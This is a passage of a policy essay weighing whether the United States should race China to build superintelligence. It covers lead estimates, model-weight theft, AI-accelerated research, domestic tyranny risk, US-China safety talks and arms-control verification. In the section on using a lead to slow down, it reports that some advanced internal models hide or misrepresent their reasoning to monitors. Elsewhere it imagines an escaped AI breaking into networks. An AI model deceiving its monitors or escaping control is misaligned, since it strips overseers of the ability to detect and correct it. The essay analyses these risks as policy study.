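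Since unanimous consent is impossible, a government could at least seek a democratic decision. It could tell the public how large it thinks each risk is, let the legislature debate the risks, and accept the result. Racing makes this harder because it encourages haste and secrecy. A government that raced in secret would have little authority from its citizens for an unusually large decision.

Amodei describes a "remarkable public backlash" against leaving AI unregulated, which is some evidence of what citizens want. But he thinks some of the hostility, especially towards data centres, comes from wider worries about the economy.

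In the poll mentioned earlier, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until it is demonstrably safe, which shows strong support for restraint by everyone. That is an easier choice than holding back alone, because if everyone waits, nobody is dominated by a rival with superintelligence. People who agree that nobody should build it yet could still disagree about whether the United States should race if China went ahead.

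A more useful survey would describe a rival that was certain to build superintelligence and ask how much extra risk of extinction people would accept to build it first. In the example where the rival is certain to succeed, racing adds 15 percentage points of risk and removes a 90% chance of domination. If most citizens would accept only 5 points for that protection, a government that raced would be taking three times the added risk they would accept.

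## Would winning the race keep citizens safe?

Many supporters of racing believe that if a country wins the race and keeps control of its AI, its citizens will be safe and free. The comparison of domination with catastrophe relied on this assumption. Some supporters add that only a country with a long lead has time to be careful.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner makes this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He expects the most dangerous period to come when AI systems take over AI research and begin improving very quickly. The United States might then need to "cash in" parts of its lead, either by delaying six months to make sure it could trust its systems or by moving much of its computing power from building stronger AI to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would give the country enough time, but a two-month lead would leave it "no margin at all for safety".

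Once an American victory looked certain, he would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with nuclear power. He considers a treaty before that point fanciful because, if a few months' lead would be decisive, either side could gain too much by starting a secret crash programme.

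The plan works only if four conditions hold:

- The lead is long enough to cover the delay.
- The country's leaders can tell when to slow down.
- They are willing to do it.
- The rival neither catches up nor attacks in the meantime.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the last two hold. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and that the United States could then frighten China into accepting American rules or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. He also takes for granted that the US government would care about safety, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

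### How long is the American lead?

In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from a few months to about nine. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that CAISI found the model about eight months behind the best American ones. The German broadcaster DW reports that China used to be up to five years behind and now lags by just a few months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the gap could widen to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a competitor's model).

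Other estimates use test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models scored 10% to 15% below American ones on average over a year, then 9% below in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. These percentages don't convert neatly into months, because two models can get similar scores on a test that is easy for both even if one is much better at difficult work.

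The estimates also leave out unreleased models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The American lead may therefore be longer than estimated, although Chinese companies could be holding models back too.

By CAISI's estimate, the United States was eight months ahead in April. A six-month delay would cut that lead to two months, which Aschenbrenner considers far too little. The two-year lead he hopes for is three times what the country had in April.

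The United States would also have to stay ahead of many Chinese companies at once. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. Tests by CAISI, a US government center, are consistent with this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release. Soon afterwards, it found that Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, was better at exploiting software flaws. Because such models are available worldwide, other countries may not be far behind China.

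### Can a country protect its lead?

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, so a spy who copies the weights has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally believed to be at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would get the companies to level four or five.

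Aschenbrenner is just as worried about theft. In June 2024 he warned that American companies would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they quickly improved their security, and that a thief who took fewer precautions could then overtake the country that made them. That period has passed and Chinese models have come closer to American ones, but theft may not be the reason. Bloomberg Intelligence says Chinese companies have taken a leaner, more efficient approach.

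Pausing makes theft more damaging. While the leading country is moving at full speed, a stolen model soon goes out of date. If the leader has paused, the thief catches up and can keep advancing alone. A country that plans to use its lead to pause for safety work therefore needs better security than one that simply races.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even perfect security would not solve the problem. If China can steal American research, it will keep pace and the United States will have no lead. If China cannot steal it, it may expect to lose the race and attack the project before it succeeds. Strict security could also make an attack easier, because it would probably require concentrating the work in fewer places. And it could drive away talented researchers who don't want to work under intense surveillance.

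This dilemma is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs a large lead that China can see. He admits that China might try a last-ditch military attack, and hopes the deal he proposes would prevent one. But China would have to trust the United States to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but China would have to decide whether to attack before that help was available.

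The dilemma leaves some middle ground. Espionage might keep China three months behind instead of eight, which could be close enough to discourage an attack and still give the United States a little time. Fear of nuclear retaliation might also deter China from attacking a well-guarded project. A country could perhaps keep a lead of several months in these ways, but counting on two years would be risky.

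### Has anyone used a lead to slow down?

A developer first has to recognise that its AI has become dangerous. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresent it. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, a country with plenty of time to spare could still fail to notice when it needed to use that time.

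Many people who build AI say they would be willing to slow down. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki as later saying that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

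Companies have taken more modest steps. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources in November 2026 and found that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. A few days later it announced the postponement of at least six weeks described earlier, which is about a quarter of the delay Aschenbrenner has in mind.

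Anthropic is right that holding back a release is different from slowing down. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Doing so might lengthen its lead, because competitors can't distil a model they can't access, but it gives safety researchers no extra time.

A company can also pause for much less time than its country can before losing its lead. If the United States is eight months ahead of China but one American company is only a month ahead of another, the leading company can pause for only a month before the other catches up. Anthropic gave a similar reason in June for not calling for an immediate one-sided pause, saying that a pause by a single company would mainly change who leads (Quartz, 2026). Only a government could make all its companies use the national lead to pause together, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems ready to. Associated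 Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries in September as still racing to build more powerful models while expressing concern about them.

### Would the first country gain a decisive advantage?

Being first may matter less than either side in this debate fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe of earlier general-purpose technologies, including electricity. They infer from it that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could delay their manufacture.

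Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to match or disrupt gradual progress. They add that a country might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by inventing it, in which case its rivals could remain competitive without the very best systems.

Sabotage could also shorten a lead, since an attack on a data centre might stop the work there almost immediately. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely severely damaged a chosen target, even during wars. Attacks on data centres also would not stop people from designing better algorithms and chips. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a project than to end it.

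If these doubts are correct, *g* is smaller in the two-government example, because racing protects citizens from a less serious danger. A winner would also still face many of the original dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if the first AGI behaves well, a more powerful successor might not, and that misuse or a gradual handover of control to machines could come years later. Rendall and colleagues add that early success with alignment could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence.

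### Could AI-driven research widen a small lead?

Unlike electricity, AI can help to design better versions of itself, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the past is a good guide. Rendall and colleagues think the first stages of this feedback loop may already have begun. They quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down.

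If AI speeds up AI research, a short lead could become a long one. Suppose that once AI reaches a certain level, it makes research ten times faster. A country that reaches that level eight months before its rival would make 80 months' worth of progress, at the old speed, before the rival does. Even a two-month lead would be worth 20 months of progress.

Suppose the leader pauses for six of its eight months. When its rival reaches the same level, the leader will have only 20 months' worth of progress, 60 fewer than if it hadn't paused. The faster AI improves, the greater the military advantage a lead gives, and the more of that advantage the leader loses by pausing to work on safety. If progress is slow, the leader loses little by pausing, but it has no decisive advantage either. A government therefore can't promise its people the full protection a lead gives against China and also promise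 to use up that lead protecting them from misaligned AI. Aschenbrenner could reply that the remaining 20 months' worth of progress would be enough. That may be true if the country starts eight months ahead and nobody steals its work, but a country that started two months ahead would have no lead left after a two-month pause.

There is some evidence that AI is speeding up research. Quartz reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. In a survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. But the survey relies on employees' own estimates, and research may not speed up as much as coding, since researchers also need computing power for experiments.

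Test scores suggest that American models did not pull away from Chinese ones during 2026, at least until October, which is evidence against the idea that AI-driven research is already widening small leads. The unreleased American models could change this conclusion, and Mills reports that recent breakthroughs have shocked the companies' own researchers. But Chinese developers can also use AI to write code, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that each round of improvement may be harder than the last. The lead could still widen suddenly, but such rapid progress would bring loss-of-control risks.

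### Would citizens still control their own government?

Katzke and Futerman argue that Americans could lose their democracy even if the United States won the race, kept control of its superintelligence and faced no threat from abroad. A company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment might be in charge of the system. If it could overpower foreign armies, it could also overpower every institution at home, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

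Aschenbrenner's own argument about dictators supports them. Obedient robots would free an American president or the head of an AI company, just like a foreign ruler, from depending on people who might rebel. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who wrote the US Constitution.

Those authors tried to protect the public by dividing power among branches of government that could restrain one another. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would work with a superintelligence. They cite a 2024 essay on superintelligence and constitutional government by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that such a system "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Courts and legislatures can restrain a president because officials, soldiers and voters will back them up. Courts and legislatures could do little to restrain a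 ruler who no longer needed these people. If nothing could restrain such power, citizens could at best hope for a benevolent despot.

One reply is that the law could settle in advance who may give a superintelligence orders, and for what purposes. Amodei lists the balance of power between state and society among five policy areas that AI will force governments to rethink. A legislature could divide control, for example by requiring the president, Congress and a court to approve any use of the system against people inside the country. Or it could require the system to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. Katzke and Futerman accept that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions.

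American presidents have had the authority to launch nuclear weapons for decades, and constitutional government has survived. This precedent is only mildly reassuring, because a superintelligence could help a president read citizens' messages, arrest journalists and replace disobedient officials, none of which a nuclear bomb can do.

Divided control is more promising, but it would slow decisions, which a government in a race may be unwilling to accept, and the people who share control could conspire. A system that refuses illegal orders would have to be well aligned, and somebody would have to decide which orders are illegal. Superintelligences under separate control might restrain one another, but then no single one would give the country a decisive advantage.

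Above all, these protections must be ready before the system is. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race may leave too little time and openness to design them. Keeping the most powerful models inside a few companies, as some of Mills's sources suggest, could reduce misuse by outsiders but leave more power with the people inside those companies. A country could win a race and remain a democracy, but racing makes this harder.

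This danger can change the comparison between racing and restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's earlier example, the United States has a 90% chance of keeping control if it builds superintelligence. If there is a 20% chance that such a victory would end democracy at home, racing carries an 18% risk of domestic tyranny, the same as the risk of Chinese domination if the United States holds back. If citizens consider these two outcomes equally bad, restraint is better however bad domination would be, because racing also carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and restraint only 2%.

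The risk of tyranny at home changes the comparison much less if China is certain to build superintelligence. If racing guarantees an American victory but raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 25%, restraint is better only if Chinese domination is less than 0.17 times as bad as catastrophe. Adding a 20% chance of tyranny at home raises that limit only to 0.20. But some citizens may consider tyranny at home worse than Chinese domination, because a ruler in Washington who feared losing office would have more reason than a distant power to control Americans' daily lives.

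## What cooperation could a government owe its own people?

Even a government determined to lead in AI can cooperate with its rival on some things. For example, Washington can call Beijing about an accident without slowing any American laboratory. A limit on the most powerful systems could end the race if both countries kept to it, but it is riskier because if one cheated, the other would be exposed. The table lists six forms of cooperation, starting with the one that needs the least trust.

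| Form of cooperation | Main danger to citizens that it reduces | What the country loses if its rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules at home | Accidents and loss of control caused by the country's own developers | Nothing extra, since there is no agreement to break, although the rules may cost some of its lead |
| Publishing safety research | Loss of control in the rival country | The rival may use the research to make its AI more powerful |
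| Crisis hotline | War that starts from a misunderstanding | A false message may delay its response |
| Shared testing standards | Accidents and loss of control in either country | The time it spends on tests that the rival only pretends to run |
| Verified limits on the largest projects | Loss of control, preventive war and domination by the rival | Its lead, and perhaps its ability to defend itself |
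| Joint project or moratorium | All the dangers of a race | The same, plus any knowledge it shared in a joint project |

Domestic safety rules protect citizens from the developers closest to them and make later offers to a rival more believable, though they are not strictly cooperation. Their main drawback is lost time. A rule that delayed every American developer by two months would use up a quarter of the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated in April 2026.

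A hotline is most useful when an accident looks like an attack. If an American AI system escaped and began breaking into Chinese networks, American officials could call their Chinese counterparts to explain what was happening and help them contain it. A rival could use the line to pass off an attack as an accident, but a government that checks such messages against its own intelligence is unlikely to lose much by having the line.

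Shared testing standards would commit both countries to check for the same dangerous abilities before they release a system or use it to build the next one. A rival could fake its results or train a system to pass the tests. The honest country would lose some time, but it would learn whether its own system was dangerous, which it needs to know anyway.

A government could adopt any of these measures and still try to win the race. Its duty to its citizens therefore gives it reason to adopt them even if it rejects every argument for slowing down.

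### Why make a rival's AI safer?

Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare sharing alignment research to an American decision during the Cold War to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A rogue Soviet officer could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons. The locks would also have given little help to Soviet leaders who had decided to attack.

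The case for sharing alignment research is less one-sided, because an AI system that reliably follows orders is more useful to a government that wants to dominate others. Suppose a rival is certain to build a superintelligence and will dominate the country if it keeps control of the system. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if the rival gets no help and 10% if the country shares its safety methods. Sharing therefore raises the chance of domination from 70% to 90%, but the country's citizens still gain as long as they think domination is less bad than catastrophe.

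Sharing methods looks worse if it also helps the rival build the system. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of succeeding without the methods and a 60% chance with them. If domination is 0.3 times as bad as catastrophe, sharing reduces the expected harm from 0.255 to 0.222 of a catastrophe. If domination is half as bad as catastrophe, sharing raises the expected harm slightly, from 0.325 to 0.33.

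A government should therefore be most willing to share methods that resemble the nuclear locks, such as ways to detect an AI's hidden aims or shut it down. It has more reason to be careful with methods that mainly make AI more capable. But even a good safety method could lead both sides to take more risks, as in the GovAI model of risk compensation.

Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail. When many developers work on a dangerous technology, the least careful one can cause a disaster for everyone. But if one country finds a way to make the technology safer, it can share the solution with all the others, which will probably want to use it. As a first step, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Sharing research would also signal that a country wanted to avoid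 a race.

### Where do US-China talks stand?

The United States and China spent much of 2026 setting up forms of cooperation that need little trust. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials saw such talks as in America's own interest because they could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

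In September Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. That month the two countries also discussed AI in their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

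Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up the alert channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Without a clear threshold, a government that has just had an embarrassing accident will be tempted to decide that it isn't serious enough to report.

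The two governments planned another round of the dialogue for November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope of the promise is unclear because he spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that chose its own targets might break a rule about any military decision but comply with one about major actions. The promise would also be hard to check, since a country could quickly change its software to no longer require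 human approval. But each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war, so the promise may hold without inspections.

None of these agreements limits how powerful either country's AI may become. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good". He said its bad elements needed careful management but he would not allow regulation to stifle it, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

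So far, the talks have done more to protect citizens from misunderstandings than from the race. They may still make stronger agreements easier to reach, because officials who have exchanged testing methods will know more about what the other side can measure and what it wants to hide.

### Why arms control is rare

Weapons are expensive, so rivals should often want to agree to build fewer of them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman calculated that the world's military spending in 2016 could have ended world poverty and paid for several other large projects. They asked why states sign so few arms treaties when the savings would be so large.

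Katzke and Futerman write that inspections strict enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that threaten a country's security. For example, inspectors who count a country's missiles may learn where they are, which would help an enemy destroy them. If the inspectors see less, they may miss hidden missiles. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without exposing too much, and for many weapons no such level exists.

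In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this idea to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They identify two features that make such technologies hard to control:

- Inspectors cannot easily distinguish military uses from civilian ones, so they need to look more closely.
- The technology is part of many military and civilian activities, so a close look reveals more secrets.

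The same AI model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector who examined every important use of AI in a country would learn a great deal about its economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would be infeasible, but they suggest separate agreements on, for example, military drones and AI that could design biological weapons.

### Are superintelligence projects easier to inspect?

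Katzke and Futerman think a treaty against building superintelligence would avoid most of this problem. With current methods, a project to build one would need the largest data centres and huge numbers of specialised chips, which should make it look different from most civilian AI work. Because nobody has built a superintelligence, no army or hospital depends on one. Inspectors could therefore look for a forbidden project without examining everything else a country does with AI.

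The construction of large data centres is already visible by satellite, so using satellites to check a treaty would reveal little that rivals could not already learn. Katzke and Futerman would add protection for whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. Any one of these methods might miss a secret project, but the project would have to evade all of them. Countries could protect military secrets by keeping the computers that run military AI separate from the data centres that inspectors visit.

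There are good reasons to doubt this would work for long. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge developers might learn to train a superintelligence across many smaller data centres. A project that needed a million chips could then use 100 sites with 10,000 chips each, and none would stand out. Counting chips as they leave the factory might help, but inspectors would need access to every country's factories. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks China is trying to build its own chip industry but is probably many years behind.

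Better algorithms could also let developers get the same result with fewer chips. If the number of chips needed fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs a million today would need about 37,000 in three years. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements will probably make it possible to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A limit on computing power would therefore become less effective each year unless the countries kept lowering it. The limit could still give safety researchers several more years, which would be valuable if they used the time well.

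The most immediate problem may be that a superintelligence project looks like a commercial one. AI companies also train their largest models in enormous data centres, and satellite images don't show what the computers inside are calculating. To find out, inspectors would need to examine the work itself, and they might see trade secrets or even copy a model. Countries could avoid judging a project's purpose by limiting every training run above a certain size. But that would also restrict commercial AI, so both countries would give up more under the agreement.

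Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections need not be perfect if the race is a trust dilemma. They also expect states to accept losing some secrets to avoid such large dangers. That makes sense for governments that share their view of the dangers, but a government that doubts the dangers will expect to lose secrets for a gain it considers speculative. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

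### The lesson of the Baruch Plan

The United States made a similar attempt to control nuclear weapons in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and inspect countries for secret work. It would punish violators, and no country could veto its punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

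The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. It also objected to the inspections and to losing its veto over punishments. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, so its leaders might not have accepted any version of the plan.

An agreement on AI would face much the same problems. If both countries froze development now, the United States would keep its lead, and China might see the agreement as a way to make that lead permanent. Inspectors would need to enter places that both governments want to keep secret. Nobody could easily punish either country for cheating. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks a ban, but enforcing an agreement that way could start the war it was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of conflict would be enough to make countries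 comply.

In other ways AI may be easier to control by agreement than the atomic bomb was. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb and had to trust others before giving it up, whereas neither the United States nor China is known to have a superintelligence. The Soviet Union could expect its own bomb to make it safer, since a bomb has no aims of its own. But a country that builds a superintelligence may lose control of it, so refusing an agreement is dangerous even for the country that wins the race.

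That difference will influence only leaders who take loss of control seriously. A president who considers AI almost completely good may see superintelligence much as Soviet leaders saw the bomb, as something his country needs and its rival wants to withhold.

Nuclear arms control was still possible after the Baruch Plan failed. In 1963, after several crises, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a narrower measure, the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But that took 17 years, and AI developers may not leave governments that much time.

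Some researchers want countries to attempt a large agreement anyway. Rendall and colleagues cite calls for international limits on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, including two proposals from 2026. These are *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, by William MacAskill, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Rendall and colleagues think a key issue is whether countries could verify such agreements and would accept the necessary monitoring. They add that plans to put advanced AI under an international agency or a single joint project face some of the obstacles that have long hindered nuclear control.

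Unlike a moratorium, a successful joint project would give the people in charge control of a superintelligence with power over both countries. Citizens of each country would need some way to hold them to account.

### Can a government rely on a rival's good faith?

Bessent warned before the Shenzhen summit that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Someone who agrees might object that a government has no right to stake its people's safety on a rival's good faith. Unlike a person who trusts a stranger and mostly risks her own safety, a government that trusts a rival risks the safety of everyone it is supposed to protect.

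A country that races still depends on what its rival does. Its people are safe only if the rival does not attack and does not lose control of an AI system built in a hurry. An agreement could at least let the government see more of what the rival is doing.

An agreement also doesn't have to depend on good faith. A government can make a conditional commitment, promising to hold back only as long as its rival does. Katzke and Futerman think such promises are too weak on their own when a country's survival is at stake, because the embarrassment of breaking one would matter little by comparison. Inspections let the other country notice cheating and respond, though they don't make cheating less attractive in itself.

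In the earlier example of two governments, with *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, cheating makes the cheater's own people less safe if inspections have more than a 20% chance of exposing it in time. If the other government never finds out, the cheater's people become 1 point safer. If it finds out in time, it starts racing too, and both peoples face 4 points of added risk. If the chance of finding out in time is *x*, cheating changes the risk to the cheater's people by an average of 4*x* − (1 − *x*), or 5*x* − 1 points, which is above zero when *x* is above 20%.

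If inspectors catch 80% of cheating in time, the honest country also risks little more by entering the agreement than by racing. Its people face 4.2 points of added risk on average if the rival cheats, compared with 4 if both countries had raced from the start. If the rival keeps its promise, they face none. So if the only alternative is a full race, the agreement is better for them as long as there is more than about a 5% chance that the rival will comply.

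An agreement not to race protects an honest country's people only if the country discovers cheating in time to respond. Suppose inspectors need three months to find a secret project and the honest country needs another four to restart its own work and catch up. The agreement then works only if the secret project needs more than seven months to produce a decisive advantage. That may be likely if AI improves gradually. If AI systems can improve themselves very quickly, even excellent inspectors might report the cheating too late.

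A country could shorten its own delay in resuming development by keeping its chips, researchers and unfinished models ready. But its rival would do the same, and a country that can resume quickly can also cheat quickly. The two countries could reduce this danger by stopping well before superintelligence, so that a cheater would need longer to reach it. They would then give up more of the benefits of advanced AI, and better algorithms would gradually shorten that time anyway.

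A government can have a duty to seek an agreement without having a duty to hold back alone. Seeking an agreement carries relatively little risk, because the government can keep developing AI during the talks and refuse a bad offer. Even failed talks may teach it something about its rival. The main risk is that the rival will use the talks to delay American safety rules or export controls while it catches up, but the government can limit this by setting a deadline.

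A government has a duty to hold back alone only in the cases described earlier, when racing would make its people less safe whatever the rival did or when its restraint would make the rival likely enough to follow. It could also take smaller steps without an agreement. For example, the United States could pause its largest projects for two months and offer to extend the pause if China allowed inspectors into Chinese data centres. If China refused, the United States would have lost some of its lead but could resume the projects.

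A government that says its rival would never accept limits should be able to point to an offer that the rival refused. By late November 2026, the United States had proposed an alert system and planned to exchange testing methods with China, but neither country had announced an offer to limit its most powerful AI. Xi gave up very little by calling for cooperation on safety. The United States could test whether he was serious by offering to open American data centres to inspectors if China opened its own.
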